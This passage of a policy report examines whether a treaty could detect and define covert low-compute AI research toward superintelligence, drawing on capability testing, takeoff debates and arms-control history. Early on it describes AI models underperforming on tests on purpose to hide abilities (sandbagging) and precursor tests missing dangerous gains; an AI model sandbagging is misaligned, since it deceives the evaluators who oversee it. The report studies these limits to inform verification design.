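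That model is now old. Barnett and Thiergart consider it possible, but very uncertain, that newer models need less help to perform as well as they can.

### What tests can establish

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on a system's abilities but never an upper one. A system that exploits a flaw in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or some further training. A system that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might even pick up the missing skills from the information it receives while working on the task.

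A model that recognises a test may also do badly on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. One proposed remedy is to train the model on correct solutions until it shows its real ability. This could work for tasks that people already know how to do, but nobody can supply correct solutions for an attack that no human has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test doesn't prove a system lacks an ability, but a long series of failures under skilled testers should still lower the estimate of what the system can do. A system's design can also rule out some abilities. For example, TRM can output only a grid, so testers don't need to check whether it can write a computer virus.

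Neither kind of reassurance would help much with a system that learns as it goes. Byrnes imagines an ASI that has never encountered cryptocurrency. It might know nothing about the subject when first asked, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand it better than any human expert. The danger would come from how fast the system could learn, which a test of its knowledge on the first day would not measure.

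#### Warning signs that arrive too late

AI companies have tried to deal with these limits by looking for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to see before dangerous ones. Early safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on a gap between the two that would give the company time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart write that this gap may be shorter than the time between tests, so that both abilities appear before anyone checks again. They add that there may be no gap, because one underlying improvement produces both at once.

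A better learning algorithm could easily be such an improvement, since it would help with almost everything. Precursor tests are therefore least dependable for the discoveries that monitoring under a treaty on low-compute research would most need to catch.

Barnett and Thiergart wrote as MIRI researchers, and their conclusion supports MIRI's case for limiting AI development instead of relying on tests. But whatever one's view of AI risk, testing requires access to the system. As Scher points out, inspectors cannot evaluate a model whose existence its developers have kept secret.

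### The dispute over sudden gains

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts two definitions of takeoff, the term for AI's move from human-level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or more. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would bring much faster growth than the world has ever had, but people would see it happening.

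Neither definition specifies when takeoff will begin. The review notes that someone can forecast AGI within a few years and still expect gradual progress afterwards.

#### Byrnes's case for a short step

Byrnes thinks it will take two years at most for a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to produce ASI. He estimates the research required at 0 to 30 person-years, which ten people could do in three years or less. At the extreme, he can imagine a single training run going from seemingly irrelevant to ASI within a week.

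Byrnes argues that a new kind of AI would attract little attention until it could do something language models cannot, because they can already write, program and answer questions. Language models learned to do these things quickly by imitating what people had written. He thinks a brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, so it would look weak for most of its development. By the time it could do impressive intellectual work, it would already have nearly everything it needed to go further, and its developers could make it larger and faster or run many copies.

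Many people expect a fast takeoff because of a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and build better ones. Byrnes thinks this loop could shorten the takeoff but isn't necessary for a fast one. He challenges those who expect slow progress to name an obstacle that would hold a brain-like system back from superintelligence for years even though it could already do impressive work.

#### The case for visible weaker versions

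In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects weaker AI systems to radically transform the world before anyone builds a powerful AGI. A cruder version of a technology is usually easier to build and nearly as useful, so somebody will probably build it first. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

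In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a sudden gain might go unnoticed because cruder versions may exist without being useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not just slower aeroplanes.

The longest reply to Byrnes's essay does name an obstacle, the time needed to make a wasteful first version as efficient as the brain. It adds that developers could combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would make it useful sooner and make progress look more like a continuation of existing trends.

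Byrnes and his critic both cite the game of Go. DeepMind's later Go programs started from random play, and Byrnes says that they needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in about 25 hours. But Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range, and the critic estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

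That would matter a great deal to a team that could not add chips. Byrnes expects a training run to adult human level to take about two weeks. If it did so on sixteen chips, a run 30 times as long would take 14 months, and one 300 times as long more than 11 years. This is only an analogy with a board game, and the team could use the time to improve its method. Still, a limit on chips might slow a takeoff that would otherwise be very fast.

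A treaty would weaken Christiano's argument in another way. He expects weaker versions to be visible because people will use them and make money from them, but nobody could openly sell a system that came from banned research. A secret team might see its work improve steadily for five years while everyone outside saw nothing until the end. Inspectors therefore need some way to see the intermediate stages, even if AI improves gradually.

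### How often do technologies jump?

Past technologies offer a rough check on the claim that sudden gains are rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts searched 37 or 38 technological trends (the article gives both numbers) for events that put progress far ahead of a projection from the earlier trend.

They found ten events that each clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at once, and another five that each clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. One of the ten was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to their weight had risen from half to twice that of TNT. In 1945 it rose to about 4,500 times that of TNT.

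Almost a third of the trends had at least one of the largest jumps, but that overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends in the hope of finding one. Each trend had only about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any given year. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a different list and finds big jumps in a smaller share of it, 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess is that perhaps four of them would count as large and clear under the AI Impacts method.

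#### Jumps that somebody could have seen coming

Some of the events in Grace's list were sudden only on the measure people were watching. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the record until they had the range to cross about 1,600 miles of ocean. People who followed only Atlantic crossings would have been surprised by a jump they could have predicted from aeroplanes' speed and range.

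High-temperature superconductors would have been harder to predict. These materials carry electricity without resistance, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found one that worked at about that temperature, and it was a ceramic, which they had not expected. A related ceramic found in 1987 worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. This is closer to what Byrnes fears, because much larger gains followed a surprise in basic science within two years.

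Sharp changes in the rate of progress often seem to come with a jump. Grace found such changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one came with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a treaty body that noticed one sudden gain should expect others to follow soon.

#### Was the transformer a jump?

AI Impacts found no substantial jumps in the two AI trends it studied, but its investigation predates most of the progress in language models. The transformer is a more recent case. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compares 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

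Gundlach and colleagues, whose figure at the scale of 2023 is 352-fold, conclude that progress in algorithms consists of long periods of small improvements with a few big changes of design. A rough sum converts both estimates into years of ordinary progress:

```
years of progress = ln(saving) / ln(yearly gain)

Ho and colleagues:         7.2-fold saving,  2.8-fold a year      1.9 years
  top of their range:      45.7-fold saving, 2.8-fold a year      3.7 years
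Gundlach and colleagues:   352-fold saving,  1.23-fold a year     28 years
```

In Gundlach's reconstruction, everything except the transformer contributed an average gain of 1.23-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the usual rate. By that standard, the transformer was not a jump on the first estimate and was a medium-sized one on the second. But the second estimate, 352-fold, is an extrapolation, and developers took several years to reach the scale it applies to, so nobody gained that much at once.

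The history of technology therefore gives some support for expecting gradual progress, but it does not show that a sudden gain is impossible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar view. The possibility it takes most seriously is a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning, that makes many new abilities possible at once. The paper considers large jumps unlikely, since sudden progress is rare in other fields that also have thresholds, but it advises caution because no theory rules jumps out.

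### Too many false alarms

Even if a covert project left a detectable signal, honest projects might produce the same one. An unusual pattern of power use could come from banned research or from a hospital analysing medical images. Inspectors would have to sort a few violations from a very large number of innocent cases.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that the world has 100,000 small clusters, of which ten belong to violators. A monitoring system raises an alert for 90 per cent of the violators and, by mistake, for 1 per cent of everyone else:

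```
true alerts:       10 × 0.90        =       9
false alerts:      99,990 × 0.01    ≈   1,000
share of alerts that are real:  9 / 1,009  ≈  0.9%
```

Only about one alert in 112 would point to a violator, although the system makes the right call 99 per cent of the time. The proportion depends mainly on the false alarms, because innocent clusters are so much more common:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
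|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% |

A second, equally accurate check would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's. It would reduce the 1,009 alerts to about 18, of which eight would be real, but it would miss one of the nine violators the first check had found. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because a laboratory doing unusual but legal work might look suspicious on both checks.

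Missing even one violator could matter more than all the false alarms. If there are ten violators and the system has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting each, the chance that it detects all of them is only about 35 per cent. A treaty on ordinary smuggling could still work at that rate, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from building an ASI might fail if the system misses a single violator.

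Nobody knows the real numbers, which could be better or worse. The example also assumes that inspectors have a list of all 100,000 clusters, which they would first have to compile. False alarms are also politically damaging, since each one could mean searching a laboratory, company or home where no violation had occurred. Governments might tire of these searches long before inspectors found all ten violators.

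### When AI systems do the research

Most of the remaining signals of a small project come from people, so automating the research would remove many of those signals. AI systems do not change employers, attend conferences or tell their families about work. Anyone who has a copy of a capable system can make more copies instead of recruiting people, which leaves fewer people who might report the project. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the two best ways of finding covert projects. Automation would weaken both, because intelligence services also learn a great deal from people.

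Today, a serious project needs both human experts and computing power. Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at research, such a project will need only computing power. If that happens before a treaty takes effect, the small number of human experts will no longer limit who can break the rules.

Scher writes that the leading AI companies are working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, though people remain important to it. He expects AI to do substantially more of this work within several years, and thinks it will probably do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. He cites OpenAI's plan in support, but the plan may not succeed. Until AI systems can do the research without people, a covert project will still need a few who know the field, and any of them might report it.

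Automation would also make any system the project produced harder to assess. Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI research could move too fast for human testers, and that people who had not taken part might not understand it well enough to know which abilities to test for.

Inspectors would have some advantages over an automated project. The project would need a copy of a capable model, so governments could try to prevent theft and limit what developers release. Constantly monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people, although it works only where inspectors know about the chips. These advantages shrink as publicly downloadable models improve.

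The chips would still limit the project. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The model would just fit, but running it would leave little room for the experiments it proposed. A smaller model would leave more room but would probably do worse research. It is unclear how much this would slow the project, because researchers disagree about how far a shortage of computing power holds back AI research once labour is cheap.

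## How have arms-control treaties dealt with small, hidden or unforeseen programmes?

Arms-control treaties have coped better with unforeseen weapons than with hidden ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a ban broad enough to cover poisons that nobody has invented yet. Finding violators has been much harder. Iraq and the Soviet Union both hid weapons programmes that employed thousands of people, and defectors did much to expose them. Governments have also hesitated to use their strongest inspection rights.

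These programmes were far larger than an AI project on sixteen chips. They are useful mainly as examples of what inspectors can miss even in a large programme.

### Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment

A uranium bomb needs a much higher proportion of the light isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, so a country building one has to separate the light atoms from the heavy ones. Fast-spinning centrifuges can do this, and most experts had concluded that Iraq was using them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

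Iraq was working on centrifuges, but it had put most of its effort into a much older machine, the calutron. A calutron shoots a beam of electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the light atoms more than those of the heavy ones. American scientists had developed it for the Manhattan Project. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* describes how the calutrons were discovered. Davis and Kay, who had both been inspectors in Iraq, wrote it in 1992, while the inspections continued.

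Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise, but at that time its inspectors looked only at nuclear material that governments had declared. They inspected two reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, while Iraqi engineers built several generations of calutrons elsewhere on the same site. The agency could have asked for a special inspection of undeclared activities, but it had never done so anywhere, and no treaty member had asked for one in Iraq.

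Export controls did not help either. Any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics that a calutron needs. Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, which did not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. The Iraqis started from unclassified American data, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) called the path they chose the one "most completely described in the scientific literature".

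Iraqi engineers also improved the old method with microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted controls that the Americans of the 1940s did not have. They designed the machines to run 55 per cent of the time, but one calutron had reached only 15 to 25 per cent by 1991, so it is unclear whether the full plant would have worked as planned. Davis and Kay think analysts underestimated the method partly because they failed to allow for such improvements.

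Inspectors found the calutrons only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms gave United Nations teams, which included IAEA inspectors, the right to enter any site. During the first team's visit in May 1991, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His testimony helped the inspectors understand a puzzling complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which had its own 175-megawatt substation.

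The teams had been giving at least six hours' notice, and each time the Iraqis had deceived them or kept them out. On 28 June they arrived at a military compound without warning. Guards refused to let them in, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. The trucks were carrying calutron parts. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

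Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq's whole nuclear programme had cost 5 to 10 billion dollars and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Iraq planned to install 70 calutrons at Tarmiya, enough to enrich uranium for one or two bombs a year, and eight were running when the Gulf War began.

A programme can be enormous and still escape notice if analysts expect a different method and inspectors check different buildings. A treaty body that looked only for large clusters of AI chips would make a similar mistake about new paradigms. The Iraqi method needed a power supply large enough for a town, which gave inspectors plenty to recognise once they knew what it was for. An AI project on a few chips would have no comparably large equipment for inspectors to recognise, even if they knew its method.

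The physicist André Gsponer (2001) rejects the official view that nobody knew about Iraq's calutrons before the 1991 Gulf War. He says he worked out in 1979 that Iraq intended to build them, but he first wrote this up in 1995, long after the discovery, and Davis and Kay date Iraq's first experiments with the method to 1982. If he was right, the failure was less in foreseeing the method than in acting on a warning. Politics may have contributed too, as Davis and Kay suggest that Iraq benefited from being favoured by the United States in its war with Iran.

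### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The IAEA responded by looking for what governments had not declared. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the change. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed inspectors' right to check that all of a country's nuclear material was under inspection. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that countries can choose to join. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, which makes hidden activities easier to find.

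The agency also changed how it plans inspections. In the 1980s its analysts studied how somebody might divert material from an inspected facility and turned the results into a list of checks for each type of facility. Inspectors then tended to focus on completing the list. The newer method, acquisition path analysis, covers a whole country. Analysts map every technically plausible route the country could take to obtain material for a bomb, split each route into steps, and plan how to detect each step.

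The IAEA gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor:

| Step on one possible route | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|
| Take uranium from the declared plant | Missing uranium |
| Make it into targets for the reactor at a hidden site | Undeclared manufacturing |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, producing plutonium | Misuse of the reactor |
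| Separate the plutonium at a hidden site | Undeclared reprocessing |

IAEA analysts assess what a country could do with its materials, equipment and skills, not whether it wants a bomb, and give priority to the routes to one that are within its reach. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that now helps them do this in the same way for every country. The software sets a detection target for each step of a route, then works out the least that inspectors must do to meet it.

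Splitting a route into steps helps because inspectors need to catch only one of them. The IAEA's older rules classed a 20 per cent chance of detection as low. If each of four steps had only that chance, and the chances were independent, the result would still be fairly good:

```
chance of detecting at least one step = 1 − (1 − p)^n

four steps at 20% each:  1 − 0.8^4 = 59%
one step at 20%:         20%
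```

A low-compute AI project might have only one step that outsiders could observe, or none.

Path analysis would have been a better guide to Iraq's programme than the expectation of centrifuges, if analysts had included calutrons among the possible routes. But it cannot include a route that no analyst has thought of. Every route to a nuclear bomb must produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so nuclear analysts can watch for those materials even if they do not know how somebody would make them. Nobody knows of a comparable intermediate product that every route to AGI must produce.

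According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the agency had plans based on this method for 133 countries by the end of 2022. In 2025, 138 countries had both an Additional Protocol and an agreement covering all their nuclear material, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news report on the agency's annual statement. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared. The IAEA says it can offer credible but not absolute assurance.

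Better planning also does little when a government keeps inspectors out. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that Iran had not let inspectors into its most sensitive plants for a year. The agency could not verify what had happened to 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The four governments are not neutral towards Iran, and they acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections. Still, they knew roughly how much uranium was unaccounted for, so they could press Iran about a specific quantity. If inspectors lost access to an AI laboratory, they would have no such figure.

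### The chemical weapons ban

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not list poisons that chemists had yet to invent, and they could not ban every dangerous chemical, because industry needs many of them. Armies used chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War, for example, and manufacturers now use both to make ordinary products.

The Chemical Weapons Convention solved both problems with its general-purpose criterion, which bans chemicals according to their intended use. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the second condition guards against false claims about the first. For example, a water company can justify a large stock of chlorine,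 but tonnes of nerve agent would be too much to pass as research samples.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is too broad to guide inspections by itself, so the convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what members must declare and what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little use except as weapons. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors are much less likely to find it.

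#### Adding Novichok to the list

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok group of nerve agents during the Cold War, years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The convention's lists of banned chemicals left them out and stayed unchanged for more than twenty years, although people had published claims about the agents. In March 2018, somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical killed a person that summer. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

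The OPCW sent a team to Salisbury at Britain's request, which took samples from the environment and the victims. Several laboratories independently confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, describes what followed in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022).

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to the treaty's list. The families were defined so broadly that they covered about 300 billion possible molecules, which would make it difficult to evade the list by slightly changing a molecule. Critics objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic and that two families might not be enough. Russia first opposed the proposal, then offered five narrower groups of its own.

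The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019. The next month, its members failed to reach a consensus on recommending the Russian one (Arms Control Association, *Updating the CWC*). Kelle traces the disagreement to one of the five groups. Russia eventually dropped that group, and the members adopted everything else in November. It was the first addition to the lists since 1997, according to Chemistry World. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

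In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries, but it was not on the list. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

As its drafters intended, the general-purpose criterion made it illegal to use the new agent as a weapon, even though the agent was on no list. But it helped only in judging the poisoning afterwards. To prevent a poisoning, officials have to recognise a suspicious chemical, and they usually need a list for that. Kelle adds that even the list is hard for them to use, because only a chemist can easily tell whether a molecule belongs to one of the listed families. Treaty drafters who want to cover unknown AI methods could also combine a broad ban with a list, but they should expect the list to lag behind new methods.

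#### Challenge inspections

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW visits any site at short notice and the host cannot refuse. No member appears to have demanded one since the convention took effect.

The dispute over Navalny shows some of the reasons. Russia first proposed a visit by OPCW experts. The OPCW had a team ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members used a milder procedure to ask Russia to clarify four points. Russia sent a long set of documents that did not address them. It also accused France, Germany, Sweden and Britain of misusing the convention. The next month, 55 members repeated the request, but they did not pursue the matter further.

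Kelle doubts that a challenge inspection would have revealed who was behind the poisoning, and he is certain that it would have further divided the members. His doubt is reasonable, because inspectors can establish what is at a site more easily than who gave an order, and a small amount of poison could have been anywhere.

This kind of reluctance is probably common. The IAEA's right to special inspections was meant for undeclared activities, but the agency had never used it when Iraq was building calutrons. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish or hostile, and it may have to accept an inspection of its own facilities in return. A challenge is therefore easiest to justify when the evidence is already strong, and evidence of low-compute AI research would usually be weak.

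### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans agents by purpose, but it has no inspectors. Part of the reason, according to an article in the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks, is that biological weapons production is harder to inspect than missile silos. Silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings. A fermenter might be producing beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system but failed, partly because they disagreed about how to protect those secrets. They also disagreed about biodefence research and export controls.

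The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but broke it on a huge scale, developing weapons in a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious, but no international inspectors had the right to visit. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

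Even an accidental release of a weapon that killed dozens of people had not settled the question. A scientist from inside the programme did far more to settle it, as an engineer had in Iraq. This gives reason to hope that whistleblowers will expose secret AI research. But both programmes employed thousands of people, many of whom could have come forward, and the Soviet one still ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik left.

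Governments can try to dispel suspicion by inviting outsiders to visit a site. Georgia did so in 2018, when outside experts visited a public health laboratory that Russia had accused of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Kelle suggests that similar visits might help with chemical weapons. These visits are useful to a government with nothing to hide, but a government that is hiding something can choose not to invite anyone.

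The convention may still have discouraged some governments from starting a programme, but their restraint would leave no evidence. Without inspections, it is hard to distinguish a country that obeys the ban from one that hides its violations well.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect tests in the air from far away, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the American government wanted seven.

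According to War on the Rocks, no technical expert had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The Soviet Union also had a reason to keep the number of inspections low, because foreign inspectors looking for a test site might learn other secrets. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five inspections might not have been enough.

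An example with invented figures shows what the extra inspections would have bought. Suppose that a country has 50 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose which to visit at random:

```
chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test

                     3 inspections    7 inspections
1 secret test             6%              14%
10 secret tests          50%              81%
```

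Real inspectors would do better, because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. Still, either number would have given little protection against a single test, though it could have made a long series risky. That may have been enough for a test ban, since one secret test would probably not have changed the balance of power, but a treaty on ASI would need more protection because a single success could be decisive. An AI project would also run many experiments first, but instruments in another country would not detect them.

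The negotiators settled for a narrower treaty, signed later in 1963, that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspections. Both countries continued testing underground, and governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

The partial ban could be verified from a distance, and it stopped both countries' open-air tests, which had spread radioactive fallout. It can still be seen as a failure, because it left a large gap by allowing underground tests, where cheating was easiest. Governments that could not verify low-compute AI research might similarly limit only large training runs. The gap could be more serious in their case, because unmonitored research might produce something that nobody had, while underground tests improved weapons that both sides already had.

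### Where the comparison with AI fails

War on the Rocks places large AI clusters between missile silos and biological laboratories. The clusters are large enough to be visible, but the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work. Low-compute research is much closer to the biological laboratories, and in some ways harder to control.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Low-compute AI |
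|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a violator must have | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A toxic chemical | An organism or toxin | Software and a few chips |
| Can inspectors test a physical sample? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a small amount quickly become a large one? | No | No | Organisms can multiply | Software copies at once |
| Civilian uses of the same work | Power and research reactors | Chemical industry | Medicine, food and research | Much of computer science |

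Physical samples let laboratories identify the poison used in Salisbury and let inspectors discover that Iraq had secretly produced a few grams of plutonium. A trained AI model is a computer file and leaves no physical residue to sample, so investigators have to find the right computer before they can examine the model.

Destroying equipment would do less to stop a small AI project than a weapons programme, because software is easy to copy. UN inspectors had Iraq's main bomb-development site blown up and its test bunker filled with concrete. Davis and Kay warned that the Iraqis still had the knowledge to start again, but rebuilding would have taken years and a great deal of money. If inspectors destroyed a small AI project's chips but missed one copy of its software, somebody could resume the work within days on similar hardware.

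Civilian uses also make AI harder to restrict than chemical or nuclear weapons. A country can do without nerve agents, and it can run most power reactors without making highly enriched uranium. But the methods that might lead to AGI could be the same ones researchers use to recognise images, control robots or study the brain. A ban wide enough to stop the dangerous work could therefore block a lot of useful research too.

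The main nuclear agreements between the superpowers had the further advantage of resting partly on both sides' acceptance that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other, as War on the Rocks points out. If a government believed that the first country to build ASI would gain a permanent lead, it would have much less reason to accept equality and much more reason to cheat.

Finally, the general-purpose criterion depends on intentions, which matter less with AI. A chemist who keeps a poison for medical research is not making a weapon, but a researcher who hopes to cure diseases with AGI could still build a system that nobody can control. A treaty that permitted all AI research with a peaceful purpose would permit some of the work it was meant to stop, so its drafters would also have to consider what the research might produce.

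## How could a treaty define the research it restricts?

A treaty could define restricted research by its method, its purpose or the capability it produces, or it could list what researchers may do and restrict everything else. Each approach would misclassify some low-compute research, because nobody can reliably predict whether a new learning method will be useful for one task or for many. The two most detailed drafts combine several approaches, and one of the drafters has said the details are unsettled.

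### Two versions of Article VIII

Both drafts come from people at MIRI, and Article VIII of each limits research. The broader version is in the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It restricts five kinds of research, including all research into AI paradigms "beyond machine learning". That clause applies to projects of any size, whether or not they succeed or aim at superintelligence, so it would probably cover most of Goertzel's work on Hyperon.

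In MIRI's narrower agreement, Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. Article VIII mentions other paradigms alongside machine learning, but in the body of the report they write only that the restrictions "may eventually expand" to such paradigms if they seem likely to lead to ASI. They list four candidates in their notes: connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring), brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms (which improve solutions by variation and selection), and "good old-fashioned AI" built from explicit rules.

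The two statements are consistent if the article covers every paradigm in principle but only promising projects in practice, in which case someone has to judge which projects are promising. If the decisive method looks like a niche subject until shortly before it succeeds, as Byrnes expects, officials applying MIRI's test would probably act too late. The book's treaty doesn't depend on that judgement, so it also covers a huge amount of harmless work.

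| | Treaty on the book's website | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigms other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards ASI |
| Better methods for today's models | Any gain in capability or efficiency | A significant gain towards superintelligence, or a dramatic saving in computation |
| Small hardware | Training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Training methods optimised to evade the limits on computation |
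| Training spread over many sites | All methods | Methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | Better designs and manufacturing |
| Work that Article VIII expressly permits | None | Research on specific applications |

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in MIRI's version could allow small improvements that add up. Muon roughly halved the computation needed for training, which a reviewer could reasonably decide was not dramatic. But ten successive halvings would cut the computation 1,024-fold, and a training run that now takes sixteen H100s five years would take them less than two days. A treaty body would have to judge each improvement together with the ones before it, or restrict small improvements too, as the book's treaty does.

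### Controlled and banned research

Under both drafts, a Research Controls division within the treaty body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned (MIRI's text uses "prohibited"). Controlled research could continue, but the government would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments could not do banned research, allow anyone in their territory to do it, or help with it in other ways, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list long because a project can span borders, for example if a company in one country hires somebody in another to operate chips in a third.

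Neither draft gives a test for choosing between the two classes, so the book's clause on other paradigms could be mild or severe. If the division classed nearly all such research as controlled, scientists would carry on with more paperwork and less privacy. If it banned most of it, several research programmes on alternatives to language models would have to close.

MIRI's agreement encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks", as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Without that condition, the list would permit dangerous research, because it also includes scientific discovery, and an AI system that could make discoveries in any science would be close to AGI. Under Article IV, the treaty body could also exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles from the ceiling on training.

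Every member state would send a representative to the Research Controls division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries of restricted research and revise those boundaries as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body could change them immediately for thirty days. Keeping a change in place for longer would be harder. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives that decision to a council of fifteen states, which would try for a day to agree and then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could carry a change. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States or China might veto restrictions on a new method in which its own laboratories were ahead. Fundamental changes would need a formal amendment, and MIRI proposes a review conference every three years.

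An emergency change would be much faster than the 27 months it took to update the chemical weapons lists after the Salisbury attack. But it could make a researcher's work illegal overnight, and neither version of Article VIII provides for projects already under way.

### Accidental discoveries

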